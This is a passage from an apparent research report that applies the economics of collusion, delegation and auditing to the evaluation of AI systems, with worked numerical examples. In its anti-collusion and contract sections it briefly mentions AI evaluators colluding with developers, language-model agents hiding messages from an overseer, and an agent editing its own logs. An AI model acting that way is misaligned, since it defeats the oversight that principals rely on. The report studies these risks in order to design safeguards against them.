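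A developer can also pay an evaluator not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose one system in ten has a flaw and neither side knows yet whether this one does. Concealment is worth 10 to the developer on average, so the developer can offer a bribe worth 5 to the evaluator. With a reward of 50 for finding a flaw, the evaluator expects to earn 5 by looking, which is just enough to match the bribe if looking is free. If looking costs 1, the evaluator takes the bribe unless the principal raises the reward to 60. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. An afternoon of automated tests might meet those conditions, but three weeks of expert work might not.

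Finally, some evaluators would never take a bribe, and the principal can't tell which. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, note that a principal who wants to deter collusion has to reward the honest ones as well. Suppose nine evaluators in ten are honest. Over ten flaws, the principal pays 500 in rewards to prevent one concealment. If a hidden flaw costs the principal less than 500, it may do better to tolerate some bribery, although developers will then have less to fear from an audit. This argument is weak for flaws that could cause a catastrophe.

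### Several evaluators with the same proof

The principal can offer a smaller reward by using more evaluators, because the developer must then bribe all of them. Suppose five independent evaluators hold the same proof, and only the first to report it earns the reward *R*. To hide the flaw, the developer must ensure that each evaluator receives at least *R*. Half of every bribe is lost, so this costs 2*R* per evaluator and 10*R* in total. Concealment is worth 100 to the developer, so a reward of 10 is enough to deter it. In general, *n* independent evaluators reduce the necessary reward to *kV*/*n*.

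If the five coordinate, the saving disappears. They can earn only one reward as a group by reporting, so a bribe worth *R* to the group is enough to keep them silent. The developer can again offer the group a benefit of 50, so the reward has to go back up to 50.

Kofman and Lawarree's prisoner's dilemma scheme uses two evaluators and adds a punishment. If only one reports a flaw, that evaluator gets a reward for proving it and the other can be punished. If their reports agree, there is no reward or punishment. Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the developer and evaluators receive the full value of any bribe. The developer has to bribe both evaluators, so it can offer each at most 50, and a reward and a punishment slightly above 50 are enough to deter concealment. An evaluator who expects the other to report the flaw will report it too, to avoid the punishment. One who expects the other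 to hide the flaw will still report it, because the reward is larger than the bribe. Both therefore report it, and the principal pays only their wages.

The scheme requires that the evaluators cannot communicate, and Kofman and Lawarree warn that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. They consider the scheme reasonable for a government or large corporation with many supervisors to choose from. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model in depth, so a principal would find it harder to keep pairing evaluators who don't know each other.

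Two full audits are also expensive, so a principal might order a follow-up only occasionally and punish liars more severely. Kofman and Lawarree show that this can fail however severe the punishment. Suppose the principal orders a follow-up after half of all clean reports, pays 90 to anyone who exposes an earlier lie, and never tells evaluators whether they are the original or the follow-up. If every evaluator expects the others to take bribes, one who finds a flaw has a one-in-three chance of being the follow-up. Reporting the flaw is then worth 90 ÷ 3 = 30 to it on average, so it accepts any bribe above 30. The developer pays one and a half bribes on average and can afford up to 67 for each. Harsher punishment doesn't help, because no lie is exposed or punished when every evaluator takes bribes.

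Telling every follow-up evaluator its position doesn't help either. The developer can save its money for the follow-up, and the original evaluator foresees this and will keep quiet for very little. The solution is to tell only some of them. A follow-up evaluator who knows its position also knows that its predecessor lied, and it won't keep quiet for less than 90. The developer doesn't know which follow-up evaluators were told, so it can't tell when it has to pay more. If the principal informs half of them, the original evaluator faces a one-in-four chance of exposure, so the punishment can now deter it. In this example, a reward of 90 and a punishment equivalent to 220 are enough to prevent collusion.

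Kofman and Lawarree caution that their negative result depends on the reward not exceeding the value of concealment. They also assume that every audit finds the truth. If a follow-up audit can find a flaw that the original evaluator honestly missed, the principal risks heavily punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

### Internal and external auditors

The 1993 paper by Kofman and Lawarree compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are costly but never collude. The best contract may use the internal auditor every time and send an external one at random.

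A variation on the bribery example shows when this makes sense. Suppose an external auditor checks one clean report in five and always finds the flaw, and an internal evaluator caught hiding it loses 100. Concealment now works 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth 80 to the developer, and the best bribe is worth 40 to the evaluator. An evaluator who hides the flaw also loses 20 on average. The reward can therefore fall from 50 to 20.

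If one system in ten has a flaw, the lower reward saves the principal an average of 3 per system. The external auditor examines 18 of every 100 systems, so the arrangement saves money overall only if an external audit costs less than about 17. If half of all systems have a flaw, the lower reward saves 15 per system and the external auditor examines only 10 of every 100, so the arrangement saves money as long as an audit costs less than 150. When flaws are rare, it may be cheaper to offer internal evaluators a generous reward, because the principal seldom has to pay it.

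This calculation assumes that the external auditor is honest. Kofman and Lawarree drop that assumption in their prisoner's dilemma paper, where every evaluator can be bribed. Their model applies to an external AI auditor that hopes for more work from the same developer.

### Whether collusion favours delegation

In the audit-purchase example, an honest evaluator who knew the developer's cost raised the principal's average gain from 2.5 to 5. Now suppose the evaluator and developer can collude, and the recipient of a bribe gets its full value. If the developer's cost is 2, the evaluator can report 8, and the pair can share the extra 6. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the pair the same total for every audit, whatever the evaluator reports. It is in effect buying from a single seller whose cost it doesn't know, so it offers 5 and gains 2.5 on average. It would gain the same by delegating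 to the evaluator, or by dealing with the developer without an evaluator.

Central control regains an advantage if bribes are costly to deliver. Suppose half of every bribe is lost in the transfer. The principal can pay the developer its reported cost, as long as this is below 6.67, and pay the evaluator a bonus equal to half the difference between 6.67 and the report. If the evaluator overstates the cost by 2, it loses 1 in bonus and receives at most 1 from the developer's bribe, so it has no reason to lie. The principal buys an audit two-thirds of the time and gains 3.33 on average. Under delegation, the evaluator pays the developer openly, so no money is lost in the transfer, and the principal still gains only 2.5.

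Economists disagree about what happens when bribes lose no value in transfer but the evaluator knows only part of what the developer knows. Mookherjee explains that delegation cannot be strictly better than central auditing if the same party proposes the side deal under both. Under central auditing, the principal can always copy delegation by making an offer only to the evaluator. If it also makes the developer an offer, the developer can refuse the evaluator's side deal and still do business with the principal, which strengthens the developer's bargaining position. The dispute is about whether this stronger position benefits the principal.

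*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) finds that when the evaluator and developer can make side deals, the principal does no better by contracting with both than by delegating to the evaluator. In the model, the developer's cost is either high or low, and the evaluator sees only an imperfect signal of it. The evaluator therefore proposes side deals that limit what a low-cost developer earns, and these deals don't always get the pair as much as they could from the principal. The principal benefits from this inefficiency. A generous direct offer to the developer would reduce it and make the pair better at colluding, so the principal does best to keep that offer as low as possible, and delegation gives the same result.

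Their model also implies that an evaluator is most valuable to the principal when it knows something about the cost but not everything. An evaluator with a useless signal is worth nothing, and so is one who knows the cost exactly, because it and the developer then collude perfectly, as in the audit-purchase example. This result assumes that the evaluator has only soft information and that the two can enforce their side deal, so it isn't a reason to keep evaluators ignorant in general.

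Gorkem Celik reached the opposite conclusion about delegation. According to Mookherjee, Celik's model allows any finite number of possible costs, and the evaluator can narrow the cost to a range. For example, it may know the cost is 1, 2 or 3, but not which. Under delegation, the evaluator offers the developer too little and buys too little from it. Delegation is generally worse because a direct offer from the principal forces the evaluator to be more generous, which reduces this distortion.

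Mookherjee attributes the disagreement to a difference in which lie the contract has to prevent. In Celik's model, a low-cost developer is tempted to claim a high cost, and a better direct offer weakens that temptation. In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, delegation creates the opposite temptation, and a better direct offer doesn't reduce it. They also note that Celik excludes side deals that involve chance, and they leave open whether their own result holds with more than two possible costs. Since the cost of cooperating with a real audit can take many values, their result is a weak basis for assuming that delegation is harmless.

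Other models differ in what the parties hide. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström study two workers whose effort the principal can't see. One worker observes how hard the other works and could take a bribe to keep quiet about it, and limited liability protects both. An audit would fit this model if one laboratory built a test and a second ran it and could see how carefully the first had worked. Mookherjee reports that delegation is optimal in a wide range of cases. The principal pays one worker, who then has reason to pay the other exactly what the principal would have chosen. This fails when neither worker's effort matters enough for the other to pay for it.

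Mookherjee and Masatoshi Tsumagari (2004) return to the case where suppliers' costs are hidden and find that putting one of two suppliers in charge of the other is always worse than dealing with both. Mookherjee suggests that this may be because the suppliers in their model can divide the work in any proportion, which gives the one in charge more room to distort the division. Mookherjee and Tsumagari also revisit the manager who knows both suppliers' costs but does none of the work, and find that if this manager can collude with the suppliers, consulting the manager is no better than delegating to the manager. Mookherjee expects delegation to cause a small loss if the manager's knowledge is good but imperfect.

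Collusion doesn't change the earlier result that hiring such a manager can help when the suppliers are complements and hurts when they are substitutes.

Delegation can be strictly better when the principal has less freedom. Bouvard and colleagues describe a 1998 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort in which the principal sees only a combined report and has to treat both agents alike. The principal therefore can't play one agent against the other, and delegation helps by giving them different roles and bargaining power. A board that receives only an average score from several anonymous evaluators would have a similar problem, though it could also solve it by asking for the individual scores. Bouvard and colleagues conclude that the results depend on detailed assumptions, particularly about how the parties collude.

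Delegation looks less harmful in these models than in models without collusion, but it outperforms central control in few of them. A principal that already receives individual reports would probably gain more by making bribes expensive than by giving evaluators the power to decide.

### Dividing the supervision

A principal can give each evaluator a different part of the system to check, instead of having several check the same thing. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks among several self-interested regulators can reduce their scope for collusion and improve social welfare. Kofman and Lawarree attribute a related point to earlier work by Laffont and Martimort, that the gains from side deals rise more than proportionally with what a supervisor knows.

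Suppose a model has a security flaw and a biological flaw. The developer gains 100 if both stay hidden but only 20 if one is revealed, because either flaw alone would lead to most of the restrictions. A single evaluator who has found both can demand 100 for its silence. Half of the bribe is lost, so the evaluator would keep only 50, and the principal has to offer it 50 for a full report.

Now suppose a security firm finds one flaw and a biology laboratory finds the other, and neither knows what the other has found. If the security firm demands 100 for its silence, the developer will refuse whenever it expects the laboratory to report. The firm can ask for at most 20 if it wants to be sure the developer accepts, and that 20 is worth only 10 to the firm. The same is true of the laboratory, so a reward of 10 each, or 20 in total, is enough.

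This works only if both evaluators make what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the developer would accept whatever its circumstances. A security firm willing to gamble that the laboratory will stay silent could ask for more, and the principal would have to offer a larger reward. If the two evaluators compare findings before they approach the developer, they can act as a single evaluator and again demand 100. But keeping them apart prevents them from sharing findings directly, and that sharing helps when communication with the centre is limited.

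### Anti-collusion measures for AI evaluators

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts measures against human collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. It then proposes ways to apply them to AI agents. The paper covers collusion among AI agents in general, but many of its proposals could apply to evaluators.

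Leniency programmes resemble the example in which only the first report earns a reward. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel, while other members that cooperated received smaller reductions. Idowu and colleagues propose that the first AI agent to break with a collusive pattern and hand over the relevant logs should escape sanctions, and that those that follow should get less favourable terms. They also suggest adding whistleblower agents that are rewarded for reporting collusion. A developer could try to influence a whistleblower agent too, as well as any agent added to watch it. Kofman and Lawarree's scheme avoids the need for ever more watchers by having two evaluators check each other.

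The proposed sanctions include penalties in training, which can also cover the earlier steps that led to the collusion. An operator could also remove an agent's tools, shared memory or communication channels, or exclude it from further work. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which AI agents set prices on competing platforms and learned to keep prices high. The researchers penalized any platform whose price rose above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as they increased the penalty.

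An audit has no equivalent of the market price. A clean report looks the same whether the system is safe or the evaluator has hidden a flaw, so the principal would need a second report, or a flaw it had planted itself, to tell the two cases apart. The simulation therefore does not show whether training penalties would stop an AI evaluator from colluding with a developer. The leniency scheme and the whistleblower agents have yet to be tested in audits.

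Idowu and colleagues also identify obstacles that human enforcers don't face to the same degree. It is hard to tell whether AI agents coordinated deliberately or arrived at rewarding behaviour by chance. An operator can also evade a ban by making a small change to the model and deploying it under a new name. A scheme that relies on a large punishment, such as the 220 in the follow-up example, does not deter an evaluator that can return the next day as a new one. Overly broad penalties could also discourage useful cooperation between evaluators.

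Preventing AI evaluators from communicating may be harder than preventing human evaluators from doing so. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which language model agents hid messages in ordinary text, and an overseer could not detect them. Copies of one model might not need to communicate, since they may respond to the same offer in the same way. In the bribery example, a principal that buys five evaluations from copies of the same model should therefore budget for a reward of 50, not 10. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that they behave differently when a developer tries to influence them.

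## Theory with incomplete contracts: who should hold the right to decide

Central control did well in the earlier models partly because the principal kept its promises. In the severity example, the principal faced an evaluator with a bias of 0.1 and promised to impose a restriction 0.1 above the reported severity, which made honest reporting worthwhile. But once the principal has an honest report of 0.6, it would rather impose 0.6 than the 0.7 it promised. If nothing holds it to the promise, the evaluator will expect it to do so and exaggerate. The principal then has to either decide based on reports it can't fully trust or let the evaluator decide.

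### Why audit contracts leave gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list causes of incomplete contracts, and two of them also arise in audits: unforeseen cases and facts that nobody can prove in court. A contract to test whether a model gives dangerous answers may not cover an agent that edits its own activity logs, because the drafters did not think of that. An evaluator and a developer may both know that the evaluator spent its last week repeating easy tests, but a court could not easily establish that a more careful evaluator would have found the flaw that this one missed.

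Principals also struggle to commit themselves credibly. A board can announce that it will audit every new model and halt any release that fails. When a model fails, the board has to weigh halting the release against a competitor's launch the following week, and there may be nobody outside the company who can force it to halt.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat an AI system's reward as an incomplete contract too, and they propose research on AI that can fill the gaps as people do, by drawing on law and culture. An AI evaluator with this ability would understand that an instruction to look for flaws does not permit it to create them.

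*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models. It defines a contract as an action paired with a reward, and traces several familiar failures to rewards that leave too much out. For example, a model rewarded for helpful answers may learn to write long ones because they score better. The paper also points out that a rule against "harmful bias" is incomplete even when strictly enforced, since the meaning of both words depends on context. An instruction to report every "serious flaw" has the same problem.

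*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll on how to pay an agent whose possible actions the principal can't list. Carroll found that the best contract is linear, meaning the agent earns a fixed share of what it produces. The result assumes that no available action could severely harm the principal. AISI does not want to make that assumption about AI agents, and it lists how to treat actions outside the contract as an open question.

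### What a strategic report is worth

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) show that an informed party reveals only which interval the truth lies in when messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and the listener can't commit to a response. The intervals become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

In the severity example, suppose the evaluator reports "low" for flaws below some boundary *t* and "high" for the rest. The principal responds with the midpoint of each interval, which is *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the condition that fixes the boundary: an evaluator who finds a flaw of exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two reports. Its preferred restriction, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

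*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], so *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the principal imposes 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An evaluator who finds a flaw of 0.3 wants a restriction of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The principal's average loss is

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

An honest evaluator limited to the same two words would draw the line at 0.5, and the principal would lose 0.021. The strategic evaluator says "high" 70 per cent of the time, so the principal learns less from hearing it. A third grade doesn't help, because a three-grade report is credible only if the bias is below 1/12. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the evaluator says "high" whatever it finds. With a bias of 0.3, the principal therefore learns nothing and loses 0.083, as it would without an evaluator.

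These figures describe the best case for reporting. Sobel notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the informed party's messages mean nothing and the listener ignores them, even if the two parties' interests are identical.

The result changes if the evaluator has hard information, meaning that it can prove how severe a flaw is, and the principal knows this. A cautious evaluator that finds the worst possible flaw will prove it. The principal can then infer that an evaluator that offers no such proof has found something milder, so an evaluator with the next-worst flaw will prove that too, and so on. The principal therefore learns how severe the flaw is and can decide for itself. But this depends on the principal knowing what the evaluator can prove. If the tests might have failed to produce proof, the principal can't tell whether a silent evaluator found a mild flaw or found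 a severe one it couldn't prove.

### Free delegation and delegation with a cap

Under free delegation, the principal's loss is *b*², which is 0.010 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.090 at a bias of 0.3. Bengt Holmström, who introduced the delegation problem in 1977, studied an intermediate arrangement in which the principal lets the informed party choose freely within an interval. For a cautious evaluator, the interval caps how strict a restriction it can choose.

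A cap of *c* matters only for flaws above *c* − *b*, because the evaluator wants less than *c* for the others. For all the flaws above that point, the evaluator chooses *c*. The principal would want the restriction for this group to match their average severity, so it should set the cap at the midpoint of the group:

*c* = ½ × [(*c* − *b*) + 1], so *c* = 1 − *b*.

*Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) gives the same cap for any bias below one half and shows that the principal's average loss is *b*²(1 − 4*b*/3). When the bias reaches one half, the cap is also one half and applies to every flaw, so the evaluator's knowledge is useless.

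| Arrangement | Average loss, bias 0.1 | Average loss, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Strategic report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Free delegation | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.3, giving the evaluator full authority is worse than having no evaluator, but giving it authority up to a cap of 0.7 is much better. For flaws below 0.4, the evaluator sets a restriction 0.3 stricter than the principal wants, and the principal loses 0.09. For the more severe 60 per cent, the evaluator always sets the restriction at 0.7, and the average loss is only 0.03. The cap lets the principal use the evaluator's knowledge to distinguish between mild flaws but not between severe ones.

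The loss of 0.090 under free delegation applies if the evaluator can go beyond a restriction of 1, perhaps by also ordering the developer to withdraw older models. If it can only block the release, that limit acts as a loose cap and the loss is 0.072, slightly less than with no evaluator. The limit makes little difference when the bias is 0.1.

If the evaluator is lenient, the principal should set a minimum restriction instead of a maximum. When the evaluator's bias is −0.3, the principal should require a restriction of at least 0.3 whatever the tests show, and its losses are the same as in the table. For example, a board that suspects its safety team of going easy on colleagues could require a month of limited access for every new model and let the team decide on anything stricter.

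Regulators already use limits of this kind on prices. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) studies a regulator who can't pay a monopolist and doesn't know its costs. When demand is linear and costs cluster around a single value, the best rule is to let the monopolist choose any price up to a cap. The cap is higher if the monopolist can shut down instead of operating at a loss. Similarly, a principal that needs a scarce evaluator to take the job may have to allow it more discretion.

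### Vetoes, intermediaries and payments

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for a report unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the severity example, free delegation is better than asking for a report for any bias below about 0.29.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme, because the veto brings back the exaggeration that delegation was meant to remove. Suppose the evaluator proposes a restriction and the board can either accept it or release the model without restrictions. An evaluator with a bias of 0.1 who finds a flaw of 0.04 wants a restriction of 0.14. If the board could infer the flaw from the proposal, it would prefer full release, since an error of 0.04 is better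 than an error of 0.1. The evaluator would therefore propose 0.2, as though it had found a flaw of 0.1. But once every evaluator who finds a mild flaw proposes 0.2, the board has reason to reject that too.

Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal should give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the evaluator has a bias of 0.3 and reports to an intermediary with a bias of 0.15. Their biases differ by only 0.15, so a two-grade report is credible, with a boundary at 0.2. After each report, the intermediary chooses 0.15 more than the principal would, and the principal loses 0.066 on average. This loss is smaller than under free delegation or a direct report, but larger than under the cap.

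Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, communication, and internal markets*, find that when the informed party can charge for its services or pay the principal, the principal chooses the arrangement with the highest combined payoff. At a bias of 0.3, the principal loses 0.007 more by delegating without payment than by receiving a worthless report, but the evaluator loses 0.173 less, so the evaluator could compensate the principal and still gain. A board might accept such a payment from one of its own departments, for example as a smaller budget. If an outside auditor offered to pay for the right to decide, the board should ask where the money was coming from.

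### When the worst flaws matter most

The table reports average losses, which understates the importance of rare catastrophes. It counts an error of 0.1 equally whether the flaw is trivial or the worst possible, and it treats too little restriction as no worse than too much. It also assumes that losses stay modest. If an arrangement missed a flaw in one system in a thousand, and the resulting loss was 1,000, that case alone would add 1 to the average, more than ten times any figure in the table.

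A steeper loss can reverse the ranking. Suppose the evaluator is lenient, with a bias of −0.1, and too little restriction is 25 times as costly as an equally large error in the other direction. The principal's losses change as follows:

| Arrangement | Both errors equally costly | Too little restriction 25 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Strategic report | 0.031 | 0.231 |
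| Free delegation | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| Delegation with the best floor | 0.0087 | 0.150 |

Free delegation drops from second place to last, because the evaluator always restricts too little, which is now the more harmful error. The principal now responds to any vague report as though the flaw were near the top of its range. A lenient evaluator finds that response far too strict, so it always gives the mildest report, and its reports become worthless. The best floor rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If too little restriction were 100 times as harmful as too much, the best floor would be about 0.91, high enough that the evaluator would never choose anything above it.

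When the evaluator is cautious, the steeper loss favours giving it more authority. The cap stops the evaluator from overreacting, but it also makes restrictions too weak for the most severe flaws. With a bias of 0.3 and the 25-fold penalty, the best cap rises from 0.7 to 0.94. A principal that kept the old cap would lose 0.27 on average, three times as much as under free delegation. A board worried about catastrophe should therefore be quicker to delegate to someone who is too strict than to someone who is slightly too lenient, and it should be wary of limiting how strict an evaluator can be.

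### Formal and real authority

The evaluator in these examples learns the severity without effort. If learning takes effort, the division of authority also affects how much the evaluator learns. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made this argument in 1997, distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. If a board always follows its evaluator's recommendation on a release, the board has formal authority but the evaluator has real authority.

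Suppose the evaluator's favourite safeguard is worth 0.9 to the principal and 0.8 to the evaluator, while the principal's favourite is worth 1 to the principal and 0.4 to the evaluator. Neither knows at first which safeguards would work, and if neither finds out, they adopt none and gain nothing. The evaluator can find out with probability *e* through effort that lowers its payoff by *e*²/2.

If the principal has no technical staff, it accepts whatever the evaluator recommends. The evaluator chooses *e* = 0.8, and the principal gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average. Now suppose the principal has staff who independently identify its favourite safeguard half the time. When they do, it overrules the evaluator. The evaluator's work now matters only half as often, so *e* falls to 0.4, and the principal gains

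0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.68.

The principal is slightly worse off with the staff, even if they cost nothing. It could do better by giving the evaluator the decision and letting the staff advise when the evaluator has found nothing. The evaluator could then no longer be overruled, *e* would rise to 0.6, and the principal would gain 0.74.

This argument against half-informed interference fails when interests diverge more. If the evaluator's favourite safeguard were worth only 0.5 to the principal, the principal would gain 0.4 without staff and 0.6 with staff who can overrule the evaluator. A committee without technical staff, such as the one Not For Private Gain describes at OpenAI, gives its evaluators strong reasons to work but has little chance of noticing when their aims differ from its own.

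The argument also assumes that the evaluator cares only about whether the principal adopts its recommendation. A principal that can verify findings could instead reward the evaluator for correct ones, whatever the principal then decides. This may be easier with an AI evaluator, because its training reward can depend only on whether the flaws it reported were real.

A principal who keeps the right to decide can also encourage the expert to work harder. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2009 model by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik in which an expert who disagrees with the principal works harder because it has to persuade the principal. Ilinov and colleagues doubt this would hold if the expert could choose what to investigate as well as how hard, since it might look for persuasive evidence instead of more evidence.

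Their own model concerns evaluators who share the principal's goals but start with different beliefs. Suppose a board is 90 per cent sure that a model is safe, and a correct decision is worth 1. An evaluator with the same belief would be right 90 per cent of the time without investigating, so it would investigate only if the cost to it were below 0.1. An evaluator who starts out undecided would investigate at any cost below 0.5. When evaluators can also choose what to investigate, Ilinov and colleagues find that the principal should pick one who leans the same way, but less strongly. The choice is the same whether the evaluator decides or only makes a recommendation. A board confident that its model is safe would therefore benefit from hiring an evaluator who leans towards that view but is less sure, and the board could still make the decision itself.

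### When several evaluators have biases

With complete contracts, two biased evaluators told the truth because the principal promised an absurd restriction if their reports differed. Without that promise, the principal responds to a disagreement with its best guess. Sobel explains that honest reporting is still possible if the evaluators' biases are small relative to the range of restrictions the principal might choose. But this requires the principal to draw a strange inference from a disagreement. If one evaluator reports 0.6 and the other 0.65, the principal would have to conclude that the flaw was far from both numbers, even though each evaluator expected the other to be honest.

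In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a principal who consults two fully informed experts in turn, with the second hearing what the first says. If both are biased in the same direction, the principal gains nothing by consulting the second and should rely on the one with the smaller bias. When two evaluators both want more restriction than the principal does, the second has little reason to correct the first's exaggeration. If their biases point in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and allowing a rebuttal can lead them to reveal everything they know. A board would therefore learn more from one cautious and one lenient evaluator than from two cautious ones. Copies of the same AI model are likely to have similar biases, so they are poor candidates for cross-checking each other.

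Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that several decisions can be easier to get right than one. Suppose a model has a security flaw and a biological flaw, and the principal chooses a separate restriction for each. A security firm and a biology laboratory both know how severe each flaw is. The firm wants a stricter security restriction than the principal does but agrees with the principal about biology, while the laboratory agrees about security but not about biology. The principal can ask the firm about the biological flaw and the laboratory about the security flaw. Neither can then influence the restriction it disagrees with the principal about, so neither gains by lying, and the principal needs no threats. Battaglini's result also covers more complicated conflicts, as long as the experts' biases point in different directions.

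This method asks each evaluator about the subject it probably knows least. A general-purpose AI evaluator may know enough about both subjects, but the principal then needs two such evaluators with different biases. Errors would also be a problem, since Battaglini assumes that both evaluators see the facts exactly.

The principal can sometimes learn from a single biased evaluator by asking it to compare flaws. Sobel describes work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showing that a statement such as "the security flaw is worse than the biological one" can be credible even when statements about either flaw alone are not. The evaluator wants both restrictions to be higher, but it gains nothing by putting the higher one on the milder flaw. In the severity example, with two independent flaws and a separate decision on each, the principal responds to a ranking by imposing ⅔ on the worse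 flaw and ⅓ on the other. The average loss per flaw is 0.056, nearly as low as the 0.054 from capped delegation at a bias of 0.3, and the principal keeps the right to decide. Ranking also works for any bias that is the same for both flaws.

Central decision-making can do worse than decentralized decision-making when each evaluator knows only part of what matters. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl study several senders who each hold a distinct but related piece of information. The senders' reports convey nothing if one receiver hears them all, but can reveal everything if there are several receivers. This counts against dividing an audit among specialists who all report privately to one board. The earlier model of divided supervision favoured dividing the work because it made bribes less profitable, so a principal may have to choose between evaluators who are harder to bribe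 and evaluators who are more informative.

### Who owns the audit

Ownership matters when a contract can't specify quality, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed this argument in 1997 to explain when governments should run prisons themselves. A private contractor can cut costs in ways that reduce quality without breaking its contract, while a public employee needs permission to do the same.

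Suppose a board pays an outside firm a fixed fee for an audit. The firm could save 10 by replacing some expert testing with an automated script, but the audit would then be worth 30 less to the board. If nobody can prove the difference in court, the firm makes the change and keeps the 10. An in-house team would have to ask the board, which would refuse.

The outside firm has a stronger incentive to improve quality. Suppose a new testing method costs 10 to develop and is worth 30 to the board. The firm owns the method and can bargain for half of its value, so it gets 15 and develops it. The in-house team has less bargaining power, because the board could use much of the method without the people who invented it. If the team can get only 7.5, it won't develop the method. By this reasoning, a board should do routine tests in-house when shortcuts are hard to detect and dangerous, and buy from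 outside when it needs new methods. Hart and his co-authors also found that the risk of corrupt procurement strengthens the case for doing the work in-house.

The same logic applies to the choice between an in-house AI evaluator and an evaluation service. A provider that charges per audit can save money by running a smaller model or giving it less time to reason, and the client may never notice. A client that runs the evaluator itself controls these settings but depends on the provider for improvements.

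Elisabetta Iossa and Patrick Legros (2004) connected ownership to auditors' effort. If an auditor's findings can't be verified, the principal can't pay for accuracy directly, because it can't tell a careful report from a guess. A stake in the asset can give the auditor its own reason to gather accurate information. An auditor with an option to buy a power plant at a fixed price, for example, benefits from finding out what the plant is worth. Shares in an AI developer would be a poor stake for a safety evaluator, since they would also reward it for allowing a profitable release. An obligation to pay part of any later damage would be better, but limited liability would weaken this incentive for the largest accidents.

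### When the principal can't promise to audit

Even a principal with the right to audit may not use it. Suppose half of all systems have a serious flaw, an audit costs the principal 10, and catching a developer who falsely reported that a system was clean is worth 50 to the principal. A developer gains 100 from an undetected lie and pays a fine of 300 if caught.

If every developer were honest, an audit would cost 10 and find nothing. The principal would stop auditing, and developers would start to lie. In equilibrium, a quarter of the developers with flawed systems lie, so one clean report in five is false. An audit is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, which equals its cost. The principal audits a quarter of clean reports, which is just enough to make lying no better than honesty.

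A larger fine does not reduce the lying. If the fine doubles to 600, the principal needs to audit only one clean report in seven, but a quarter of the developers with flawed systems still lie, because if fewer did, an audit would not be worth its cost. The same mechanism explains why a heavier penalty on an AI solver led its AI auditor to check less often.

Hiring an evaluator can solve this problem. The principal could promise the evaluator 200 for each proven lie. If an investigation costs the evaluator 10, it will investigate as long as at least one clean report in 20 is false, so lying becomes much rarer. The principal would not want to pay 200 to catch a lie that costs it 50, but it has already signed the contract. The fine of 300 exceeds the reward, so the developer and the evaluator can't profit by staging a lie and splitting the 200. Roland Strausz made a related case for delegated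 monitoring in 1997. When a principal monitors a worker herself and can't prove how carefully she does it, her contract with the worker also affects her own incentive to monitor. If she hires a supervisor, she can set the worker's and the supervisor's incentives separately.

Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, proposes limiting what the principal learns. A principal needs some information from the developer to choose sensible terms, but too much removes the reason to audit. In his model, the informed party reports to a mediator, who chooses a contract by lottery, with odds that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report. In the example above, a mediator could assign all the safe systems and a quarter of the flawed ones to a contract with light testing. The principal would know that one in five systems under this contract had a flaw, so it would still have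 a reason to audit. Pollrich shows that offering developers a simple menu of contracts is generally worse. He suggests that negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency works out a rule with the parties it will affect, could serve as the mediator.

A related problem arises when the principal can't commit to future prices. A testing firm that reveals it can finish a job in two days may be paid for only two days in its next contract. Shin and Strausz (2014), in *Delegation and Dynamic Incentives*, find that delegation can lead the agent to reveal such information earlier. In their model, production needs labour, whose efficiency only the agent knows, and capital, which either side can control. The principal would have to pay an efficient agent a large sum early on to reveal its efficiency, but an inefficient agent could then pretend to be efficient, take the money and leave.

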